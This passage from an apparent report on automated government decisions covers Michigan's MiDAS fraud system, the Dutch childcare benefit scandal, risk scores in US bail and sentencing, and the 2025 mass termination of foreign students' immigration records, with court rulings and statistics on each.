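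The consulting firm CSG, which helped write the tender, had suggested a less drastic plan in which the software would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. The plan still favoured the software, since an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh. Their hesitation had probably protected some claimants.

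Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, write that underfunded American agencies have automated for several reasons, notably to contain costs. Michigan's agency had laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, the year before it installed the $47 million system. The layoffs were a choice, but after them the agency could hardly have sent every mismatch to an examiner.

Fraud cases nearly quadrupled between 2009 and 2012, before MiDAS existed, reaching 10,535. They fell to 7,164 in 2013, then rose to 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015. The 2014 figure is more than triple that of 2013, an unusually low year, but little more than double that of 2012. The software therefore accelerated a campaign against fraud that had already begun.

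### The 93% error rate

The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, the US Labor Department told the agency that an automated system could not make these findings and that claimants must first have a chance to rebut the allegations. The director replied that federal rules contained no such limit. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and the district court later observed that MiDAS was clearly not such a representative.

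Congressman Sander Levin pressed the state to review the old findings. The first results, reported by the Associated Press (2017), covered 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency overturned 20,965 of them and upheld 1,462, which gives the widely quoted error rate of 93%. The agency's final results, published that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), showed a lower error rate for fully automated findings.

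| Findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first results | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated, final results | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by MiDAS, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% figure is better to quote because it covers more cases. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. They still owed the overpayment, but not a penalty of four times that amount, so neither figure is the share of people who owed nothing.

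Staff involvement lowered the error rate, but not to an acceptable level, partly because employees could use the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. Halfway through its review of the cases that staff had handled, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of the reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter. The gap between 85% and 44% is only a rough measure of how much human review helped, because the cases referred to staff may have been different from the start.

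As with Robodebt, a hearing could expose a wrong fraud finding, but most of the people accused never had one. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or roughly 7%. The state's auditor general found in 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of the computer's findings on appeal, dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency.

### Cahoo: a right that depended on timing

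Five people brought the Cahoo case in 2017 against agency officials and the companies that helped build MiDAS. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let their due process claim continue. At that stage the judges had to assume the allegations were true. They held that any reasonable official would have known it was unconstitutional to take people's benefits and tax refunds without giving them a meaningful chance to respond. They relied partly on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 welfare case, and ruled that using software made no difference.

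The case narrowed as evidence came in. The district court refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, and dismissed the claim of Hyon Pak, who had received the older, clearer questionnaires and whose case had been decided by staff. It held that the MiDAS questionnaires were unconstitutionally vague, but left it to a jury to decide what harm they had done to the other four plaintiffs. Some of the evidence was unfavorable to the plaintiffs. Cahoo had deleted emails from the agency, and Kristen Mendyk admitted misreporting her wages, though she said it was a mistake.

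In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ended the claims against the last two officials. American officials are immune from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. *Goldberg* protected people whose benefits the state was about to stop, but the four plaintiffs had finished collecting benefits before the agency accused them. They lost refunds, wages or new benefits months or years later, after the agency had issued notices and offered an appeal. The judges found no earlier case that clearly prohibited such a procedure. They did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional, and claims against two of the companies remained pending.

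The court treated the long delay before collection as a protection because it left time to appeal, but the delay also made it more likely that someone who had stopped checking an old account would not read the notice. The immunity rule also favours new methods, because courts judge due process with the flexible test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. An agency that changes its procedure can often point out that no earlier case had quite the same facts.

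### Bauserman: eight years to a settlement

In December 2014 the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearing office returned his case to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015, before the case was resolved. In September the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

Bauserman and others sued the agency in state court that year. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed the case because they had filed more than six months after the agency's notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month limit ran from the date the agency first took a person's property, so Bauserman had filed in time. The agency then argued that nobody could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution.

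In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three. The majority held that people could sue for damages because the constitution had not left enforcement of due process to another branch of government and no existing remedy was adequate. Two of the three dissenters said that only the legislature could create such a right to sue. The third objected to the majority's new test and said that an older test, which let courts allow damages in some cases, did not justify them here. The court did not decide whether MiDAS had violated due process, since the allegations still had to be proved.

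The case never went to trial, because the state agreed in October 2022, three months after the ruling, to settle for $20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, with payments due by the end of March, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, from the claimants' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, reports that more than 3,000 people would share the money, which works out at less than $6,700 each before legal fees.

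The agency has said that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement covered only those who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard. Most of the others got no compensation for the accusation itself. After its review, the agency separately refunded about $20.8 million that it should not have taken.

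A third lawsuit produced faster results because it sought to change the procedure. It was filed in 2015 and ended in February 2017 with a settlement that made the end of automated findings binding, as the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency also agreed to review past findings and give people proper notice before collecting. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

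### How the Dutch tax office chose files

The Dutch childcare benefit helps working parents pay for nurseries and childminders. The tax office pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and settles the correct amount later. This gets money to families quickly, but any error leaves them with a debt, often for a year or more of childcare.

From 2013 the tax office used a risk classification model to decide which claims to check. The model was trained on past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored each new claim, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why a claim had scored highly, so they began with a suspicion they could not assess. Until 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

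Investigators, rather than the model, selected some of the families who were harmed. After a television report in 2013 about Bulgarians who had claimed Dutch benefits fraudulently, politicians demanded tougher action. The tax office set up a team that investigated childminding agencies and treated all parents who used a suspect agency as likely cheats. In 2014 it stopped payments to a few hundred families connected with one agency in Eindhoven before establishing that any of them had done wrong.

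### Why a small fault meant repaying everything

Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves and keep proof. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, or if a contract lacked a required detail, the tax office often decided they had no right to any benefit for that year.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and the mother owes the other €2,000, but she can prove she paid only €1,800 of it. A proportionate rule would recognise €11,800 of costs and a benefit of about €9,833, so she would repay €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full €10,000, 60 times as much. The tax office could demand this even though the childminder had looked after the child and the money had gone on childcare.

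Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out the usual affordable payment plan. Some families lost their homes or jobs, or fell into debts that lasted for years. Parents had the burden of proof, but many could not find out which document was missing. Some later obtained their files, but officials had blacked out page after page.

### Why the highest administrative court agreed

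Parents could appeal, first to a district court and then to the Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government. For about a decade the Council upheld the all-or-nothing rule. It interpreted the childcare law as entitling parents to benefits only if they could show that they had paid all their costs. Another law required anyone who was overpaid to repay the whole excess, and the Council took this to mean that neither officials nor judges could reduce the debt because of hardship.

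Neither law plainly required this result. Some district judges ruled for parents, but the Council overturned such decisions, and other judges followed its rulings. The Council valued consistency and believed that Parliament had wanted strict enforcement. On 23 October 2019, although the law had not changed, it ruled instead that parents who had paid part of their share could keep a proportionate part of the benefit, and that the tax office had to consider whether full recovery would be unreasonably harsh. In a 2021 review of its own decisions, the Council acknowledged that it had kept to its strict approach for too long, and its chairman apologised.

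Warnings had come before 2019. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families from the Eindhoven case and recommended compensation. Earlier that year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had written in a memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020, after journalists and two members of Parliament had exposed much of the scandal.

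### Findings and compensation

A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found in December 2020 that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, Parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the following month. A broader parliamentary inquiry concluded in February 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to the people affected, and that a similar scandal could happen again.

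The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had no lawful reason to use nationality in the risk model and that doing so was discriminatory. The office had also kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million people, which it did not need to decide claims. The authority fined the office €2.75 million in 2021, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. A court had already stopped SyRI, a different Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020.

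The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled or took over many of their debts. Nearly 70,000 parents applied before applications closed, and by 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many say they lost far more than €30,000, and those claims need individual assessment, which has been slow. In 2025 the government, with Palmen now the junior minister responsible, was aiming to finish in 2027, more than a decade after the Eindhoven families lost their payments. The expected cost has risen from about €500 million to well over €5 billion.

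### How much depended on the software

Michigan's experience strongly supports the claim that cheap automation displaced procedure. Its agency had a slower way to make the same decision, which used clearer forms and required an employee to think about the case. The agency asked for software that would work without staff, and fraud findings then more than doubled from their 2012 level. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's findings. Fully automated findings were wrong about twice as often as those staff had handled.

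Even in Michigan, people made the worst rules. The agency chose to treat a failure to respond as fraud, and the law allowed the fourfold penalty. An examiner applying those rules by hand would have accused many of the same people, as the 44% reversal rate suggests. Automation let the agency apply the rules to tens of thousands of old claims, with fewer employees who might have hesitated.

The Dutch case supports the claim much less. The model made it cheaper to choose whom to investigate, and it unfairly directed suspicion at people without Dutch nationality. But an official still examined the file, and the all-or-nothing rule was older than the model. Without the model, the Eindhoven families would still have lost their payments, and any parent with a missing receipt could still have faced a ruinous demand. Selecting files at random would have spread the harm more evenly, but the demands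 would have been just as large.

Appeals also failed for different reasons in the two places. In Michigan, most people who got a hearing had the fraud finding overturned, so better notice and more time to reply would have prevented much of the harm. Dutch parents could go before a judge and still lose, because the court interpreted the law to mean that it did not matter whether they had been honest or had paid nearly everything. More procedural protections would have helped them little until the Council of State changed the rule.

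## Risk scores in sentencing and bail

In American criminal courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, and the judge reads this risk score before setting bail or passing sentence. The defendant still gets a lawyer and a hearing, and the judge still makes the decision. In Michigan and the Netherlands, by contrast, officials acted first and people had to go to a judge afterwards. Risk scores could displace legal procedure only within the hearing, if judges deferred to the score instead of thinking about the case.

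Probation and parole departments used risk scores first, to decide how closely to supervise people. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that 28 states use them at sentencing, as do some counties in at least seven more.

### How to build and read a score

Analysts build a risk score from the records of people whose later conduct is known. They identify which facts were associated with reoffending and assign points to each, and a defendant's score is the total. Virginia's sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find what predicted a new felony conviction within three years. It assigned points based on age, sex, employment, marital status, type of offence and criminal record.

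Somebody then has to divide the scores into grades. In the formula that Kentucky used for bail from March 2011, reproduced by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, a total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. These cutoffs can reflect policy more than statistics. Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the commission set the limit for "low risk" to include the quarter with the lowest scores.

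Northpointe's COMPAS, the best-known commercial tool, uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime. The scores rank the person against a comparison group, so a 9 does not mean a 90% chance of reoffending. Northpointe says in its guide that the tool predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

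The meaning of "high risk" also depends on the base rate, the share of all defendants who go on to reoffend. In the more favourable studies, COMPAS is about as accurate as a tool that flags half of the people who will reoffend and a fifth of those who will not.

| Out of 1,000 defendants | Base rate 30% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Will reoffend, and rated high risk | 150 | 50 |
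| Will not reoffend | 700 | 900 |
| Will not reoffend, but rated high risk | 140 | 180 |
| Share of the high-risk group that reoffends | 52% | 22% |

Violent crime is rarer than crime in general, so a high score for violence is closer to the right-hand column, where nearly four out of five people labeled high-risk would not reoffend. The label is still informative, since only 6.5% of the other defendants in that column reoffend, less than a third of the rate in the high-risk group. But a judge who sees a tall bar on a chart with no percentages could easily assume that the defendant will probably reoffend.

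### The Loomis case

In early 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences, saying he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had only driven the car later, and pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but under the plea deal the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

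A corrections officer prepared a background report for the judge and attached a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high on all three scales. The report warned that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

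Eric Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process in three ways. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis argued first that a defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the score because Northpointe treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any mistakes. A defendant can use the report to show that it miscounts his earlier arrests, but without the weights he can't show that the formula gives arrests too many points.

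He next argued that the score described a group, while Wisconsin law entitles each defendant to an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if a score were decisive, but thought that a score used as one factor among several gives the judge more information for an individual sentence.

Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS takes account of sex. The two sides could not agree on how it did so, because the formula was secret. The court accepted that men reoffend more often on average and that a tool ignoring sex would therefore misjudge both men and women. The court also said Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his sex.

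The ruling did restrict the use of scores. A judge may use one to help divert a low-risk offender from prison or to set the conditions of probation, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently, and any report with a COMPAS score must carry five warnings:

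- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
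- Its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it concluded that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight". At a later hearing, the judge had said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that the other reasons were sufficient. Yet at the original sentencing, the judge had named the risk assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation. A judge can meet the court's standard by giving the usual reasons and adding that they would have been enough without the score, and nobody else can check whether that is true.

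Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, wanted judges to explain on the record how strong and how relevant the tool was. She wrote that lawyers for both sides had few answers when the justices asked how COMPAS worked, and that the court had turned down Northpointe's offer to explain it in writing. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

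### Whether warnings help

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that the warnings would not work. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about scores for minority offenders does not learn how serious the problem is or how much to discount the score. Because the formula is secret, the judge cannot find out whether a discount is too small or too large. The comment also predicted that judges would be reluctant to go against a number that looks scientific. It cited anchoring, in which a figure pulls later judgements towards it even when the person knows the figure is weak. A judge who sees an unexpectedly high score might lengthen a sentence without realising why. The comment favoured excluding secret tools altogether, or limiting the use of scores until there was more research.

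The argument about discounting is persuasive, because even a statistician could not correct for an error of unknown size. Researchers have since tested the prediction about deference in several states.

### Kentucky: judges who kept their habits

Kentucky judges often make the first bail decision by telephone, in a few minutes, after a court officer has interviewed the defendant. In June 2011 a new law required them to consider the defendant's risk score. It also made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could depart from it if they gave a reason.

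The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the change using records of more than a million cases. According to a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. Judges set money bail less often at first, but many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway. The small increase in releases faded as judges returned to their earlier practice. More of the released defendants also missed court dates or were arrested again.

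Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Kentucky already calculated risk scores before 2011, when a law attached a lenient recommendation to scores below the high-risk line. Albright compared similar defendants on either side of that line, before and after the change, and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases, although the prediction had not changed. Judges probably follow the state's recommendation because it gives them an excuse if someone they release commits a crime.

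Judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Overrides are supposed to protect people from a crude formula, but in this case they made treatment less equal.

Albright's results are consistent with Stevenson's, because a recommendation can strongly affect cases near a cutoff score without changing most decisions. In a large mid-Atlantic city, release rates also dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although judges there frequently detained people recommended for release and released people recommended for detention.

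### Virginia: leniency for the young

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent offenders in July 2002. The front sheet of the guidelines had a box that a probation officer or prosecutor ticked if the defendant scored low enough for an alternative to jail or prison. Judges could find the score on a later page, but it came with no estimate of the defendant's chance of reoffending.

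Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. Defendants one point apart should be about equally dangerous, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off shows the effect of the recommendation for diversion. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This is good evidence that a label can affect a sentence, which was the concern in the Harvard comment. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the guidelines recommended for diversion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges seldom go against a score.

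Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after 2002. Low scorers got shorter sentences and high scorers got longer ones, but the total use of jail and prison for nonviolent offenders did not change. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so they get high risk scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. The tool raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Judges who overrode the score for a 20-year-old may have accepted the prediction but thought that a young person deserved less blame, which the formula does not measure.

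The final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concluded that if judges had strictly followed the risk assessments, incarceration would have fallen overall, but young defendants would have received longer sentences. Deliberation therefore did harm as well as good here, and some low-risk people went to jail because a judge disagreed with the assessment.

Virginia used risk scores for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, the same explanation Albright offers for bail in Kentucky.

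### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool's published formula uses nine facts, which are the defendant's age and items from the criminal record, such as convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or sex. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received the scores and a recommendation only in the even-numbered ones. In both groups, the judge decided whether to release the defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash.

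Across about 1,900 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Weak evidence suggested that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men rated as risky.

A follow-up analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that showing judges the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions. The formula by itself generally did worse than the judge and was harsher. In 20.7% of the cases in which the judge had not seen the score, the judge released the defendant on a signature where the formula would have recommended cash bail. A later version of the analysis tested a language model in the judge's place. It also did worse, though it was much weaker than the models of 2026.

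The trial's main weakness is that the early analysis covers a single judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out. A judge who sees scores in half the cases may also start to decide the other half differently, which would distort the comparison. Researchers have since run a second trial of the same tool in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to compare judges alone, judges with the score, and the score alone, using records of everything the judges could see when they decided.

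### The case for using scores

Whether a risk score is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Money bail is also a quick procedure, and it measures wealth instead of danger. Two people with the same record and the same charge can both get bail of $1,000, and only the one who can pay goes home. In 2017, New Jersey almost eliminated money bail and adopted a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. It also added procedure by requiring a hearing with a lawyer before a court could detain someone until trial. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by more than 40% between 2015 and 2018, although part of the fall came before the law took effect.

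Scores can also replace a judge's intuition. The Wisconsin court observed that judges and corrections officers often rely on instinct or standard practice to decide matters such as how long to supervise someone. Defendants cannot question that instinct in court. If a score's formula is published, a defence lawyer can recalculate the score, find a conviction that belongs to somebody else, and argue that an old missed court date should count for less. Researchers can also test the formula on thousands of cases.

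Secrecy does not seem to make risk scores more accurate either. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which tools with two inputs predicted as well as COMPAS, which can use 136. They also report that the best model they could build for Virginia explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

Some advocates hope for large gains. In a simulation by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm that decided who stayed in jail before trial could have cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. Stevenson and Doleac think such estimates are too high, because they count every decision that departs from the prediction as a mistake, even when the judge was deliberately lenient towards a young defendant.

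A published formula can still misrepresent someone. The Intercept (2020) interviewed Demontez Campbell, whom police arrested in Hardin County, Kentucky, after what he described as a domestic dispute. Officials considered him a flight risk because he came from Louisville, an hour's drive away, though he lived in the house where the police had found him. Campbell said that on paper his past made him look like a hardened criminal. A judge might have corrected that impression by asking him a few questions.

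The dispute over race began with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated as higher risk. Northpointe replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both descriptions can be true. When one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, no imperfect tool can equalise both the error rates and the meaning of the score. In the table above, the tool makes the same proportion of mistakes in both columns, but a "high risk" rating means a 52% chance of reoffending in one and 22% in the other. Which kind of equality matters more is a moral question. The records are also a problem because arrests and convictions partly reflect whom the police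 choose to watch.

### Courts and legislatures in 2025 and 2026

*Loomis* remains the leading decision, and courts have since put few limits on risk scores. Legislatures have taken different approaches to bail. California's passed a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment, but voters rejected it in 2020. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023.

Kentucky still uses money bail. According to Lindsey's *Justice on a Budget*, the state legislature capped the bail that a charity may post at $5,000, after a man whom a charity had bailed out killed a teenager in a car crash. A bill in the Kentucky General Assembly, *AN ACT relating to pretrial release* (2025), would have restricted money bail to certain high-risk defendants and created a detention hearing for some of the others. The bill's last recorded action was its referral to a committee in February 2025.

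Kentucky had earlier introduced a programme, between 2013 and 2017, that automatically released people arrested for certain misdemeanours if their risk scores were low, without a judge's decision. A mistake in these cases favoured the defendant, who had no reason to want a hearing.

Louisiana has used a risk score to rule out parole. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, summarising a ProPublica investigation, describes a blind 70-year-old prisoner in a wheelchair, with no disciplinary offences, whom the state's software rated a moderate risk. That rating automatically made him ineligible for parole. The limits in *Loomis* would not have helped him, because they apply only to sentencing judges in Wisconsin.

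Prisons are starting to use newer AI as well. InternetUA reports that Michigan planned to start a pilot in several men's prisons in December 2026, using software from the non-profit Recidiviz to predict violence. A committee of prison staff used to choose each prisoner's security level, which affects where he lives and what programmes he can join. The department expects predictions to become about 30% more accurate but has not explained how it got that figure.

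Some lawyers use AI to reopen sentences. *AI-Powered Resentencing* describes Redo.io, a platform that searches prison records for people serving excessive terms for non-serious offences and recommends them to public defenders and prosecutors, who can ask a court to look again. This cheap search leads to a review that most of these prisoners would not otherwise get, although the platform's page does not show how often courts then reduce the sentence.

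Officials considering such tools have mostly had guidance rather than binding rules. In September 2026 a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, published Roberts (2026), *Critical Case Studies*, which applies its method for assessing AI tools to three hypothetical uses.

### Whether scores displaced deliberation

The evidence that risk scores have crowded out bail and sentencing hearings is weak. Hearings still take place before the decision, so crowding out could only mean that they have become a formality. If judges had merely ratified the scores, they would have released nearly all of Kentucky's low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and diverted nearly all of the Virginia offenders recommended for diversion. They did neither, and the effect of the scores faded in both states.

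Cost helps explain the difference from Michigan's fraud findings. Michigan's agency saved an examiner's time whenever the computer decided a case. A court that buys a risk tool still pays for the judge, the courtroom and the lawyers, and somebody also has to fill in the tool's form. The score protects judges from blame more than it saves them time, and they seem to accept that protection mainly when they were already undecided.

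However, a judge who overrides a score has not necessarily thought carefully about the case. A Kentucky judge who sets the usual bail after a short telephone call may have ignored both the score and the defendant's circumstances. These studies measure how often judges disagreed with the tool, not how much attention they gave the defendant. Hearings may also have been partly a formality before scores were introduced.

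Risk scores can also affect a sentence before the hearing, during plea negotiations. In Virginia, almost nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and the score was available while the lawyers negotiated. A prosecutor could use a high score to press for a longer sentence, and the judge would see only the agreed result. Judges still have to approve such deals, but *Loomis* requires the judge, not the prosecutor, to give reasons.

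Louisiana's parole rule is a clear and simple case of crowding out, since nobody considers whether to release a prisoner whose score is above the limit. The software need not be more accurate or persuasive than COMPAS to have this effect, because Louisiana law makes the score decisive and lets no official overrule it. Wisconsin's highest court, by contrast, forbade judges to treat a score as decisive.

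## Mass cancellations of visas, grants and child benefit in 2025

In 2025, officials in the United States and Britain used computers to draw up lists and acted on them before hearing from the people named. Judges who read risk scores, by contrast, still held a hearing before deciding. US officials ended the immigration records of thousands of foreign students and cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, while the British tax authority suspended child benefit for 23,794 families. Officials or courts undid much of this within weeks or months, whereas Robodebt lasted more than four years.

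### Foreign students and a police database

A foreign student needs a visa to enter the United States and legal status to stay. The government tracks that status in SEVIS, the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System, where universities report enrolment and graduation. Before 2025 the government rarely ended a record on its own initiative. The office that runs SEVIS did so about six times in 2024 and about 5,500 times between January and early May 2025, according to *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a March 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in favour of one of the affected students.

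The increase came from a Department of Homeland Security programme called the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. The court traced the programme to a January 2025 executive order against antisemitism, although the search covered only police records. Andre Watson, a senior official at the department, explained the method to Judge Ana Reyes in April, according to the same court's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). Staff ran just under 1.3 million students' names in batches through the National Crime Information Center, a police database, and got over 16,000 hits. They narrowed these to just over 6,400 and sent the names to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas. With help from contractors, 10 to 20 employees ran the names in two to three weeks.

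A hit did not mean that the student had committed a crime. Watson agreed that the database includes people who were arrested but never convicted, and even missing persons. He said his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. If they did nothing else, they had between three and nine minutes for each of the 16,000 hits. Part of their work was to confirm that the police and student records belonged to the same person. They did this well, and a later check found only 23 false matches.

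Officials matched students to the correct records but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Under federal rules, a student loses status over a crime only after a conviction for a violent offence that carries more than a year in prison. Akshar Patel, a student in Wisconsin, had faced a reckless driving charge in Texas for speeding. The prosecutor dismissed the charge, and Patel said he had disclosed it to the government at least twice. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's shoplifting charge was dismissed after she did community service, and the officials' spreadsheet listed the dismissal in capital letters. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, concludes that it is unclear whether the review spared anyone.

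Emails about one batch show how fast the last stage went. On the afternoon of 1 April, Watson sent the State Department 735 names, including Patel's. The department replied within a day, identifying which students had valid visas and asking Homeland Security to end the records of those who did not. Fifteen minutes later, or just over a second per name, a Homeland Security official told staff to end the records of everyone on the list. The emails show that Homeland Security made that decision, although a later court ruling, quoted by Reason, attributed the 15 minutes to the State Department.

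### What students learned, and what judges ordered

Bushireddy had no warning before her record ended. Her university told her the next day and passed on the government's reason, which did not identify the incident: "Individual identified in criminal records check and/or has had their VISA revoked." According to the department's website, students in this position could no longer work and had to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately.

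In court, the government's lawyer gave a milder account, saying that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along and that ending a record was a "red flag" to make a university or another agency look into the student. He conceded that whoever ended Patel's record had chosen a poorly fitting reason from a drop-down menu. Reyes pointed out that the department could have written to the universities instead.

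By the end of April, students had filed about 60 lawsuits. Bushireddy sued on 11 April, a week after losing her record, and ten days later a judge ordered the government to reactivate it. On 25 April the government restored all the records it had ended under the programme. Kuck, a lawyer interviewed in Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025), said the government "got tired of losing."

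On 22 May a federal judge in California, Jeffrey White, issued a nationwide order against further terminations, which he said would give students "a measure of stability and certainty" (JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025)). The order also barred the government from arresting students because of the terminations. In August an appeals court kept the order nationwide but let the government arrest students on the basis of new and unrelated information (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*).

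Judges continued to rule for students in 2026, deciding in favor of Patel in February, Bushireddy in March and a researcher in South Dakota in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). They found the terminations "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency cannot reasonably explain, so the judge in Bushireddy's case did not need to decide whether the lack of notice and a hearing also violated the Constitution.

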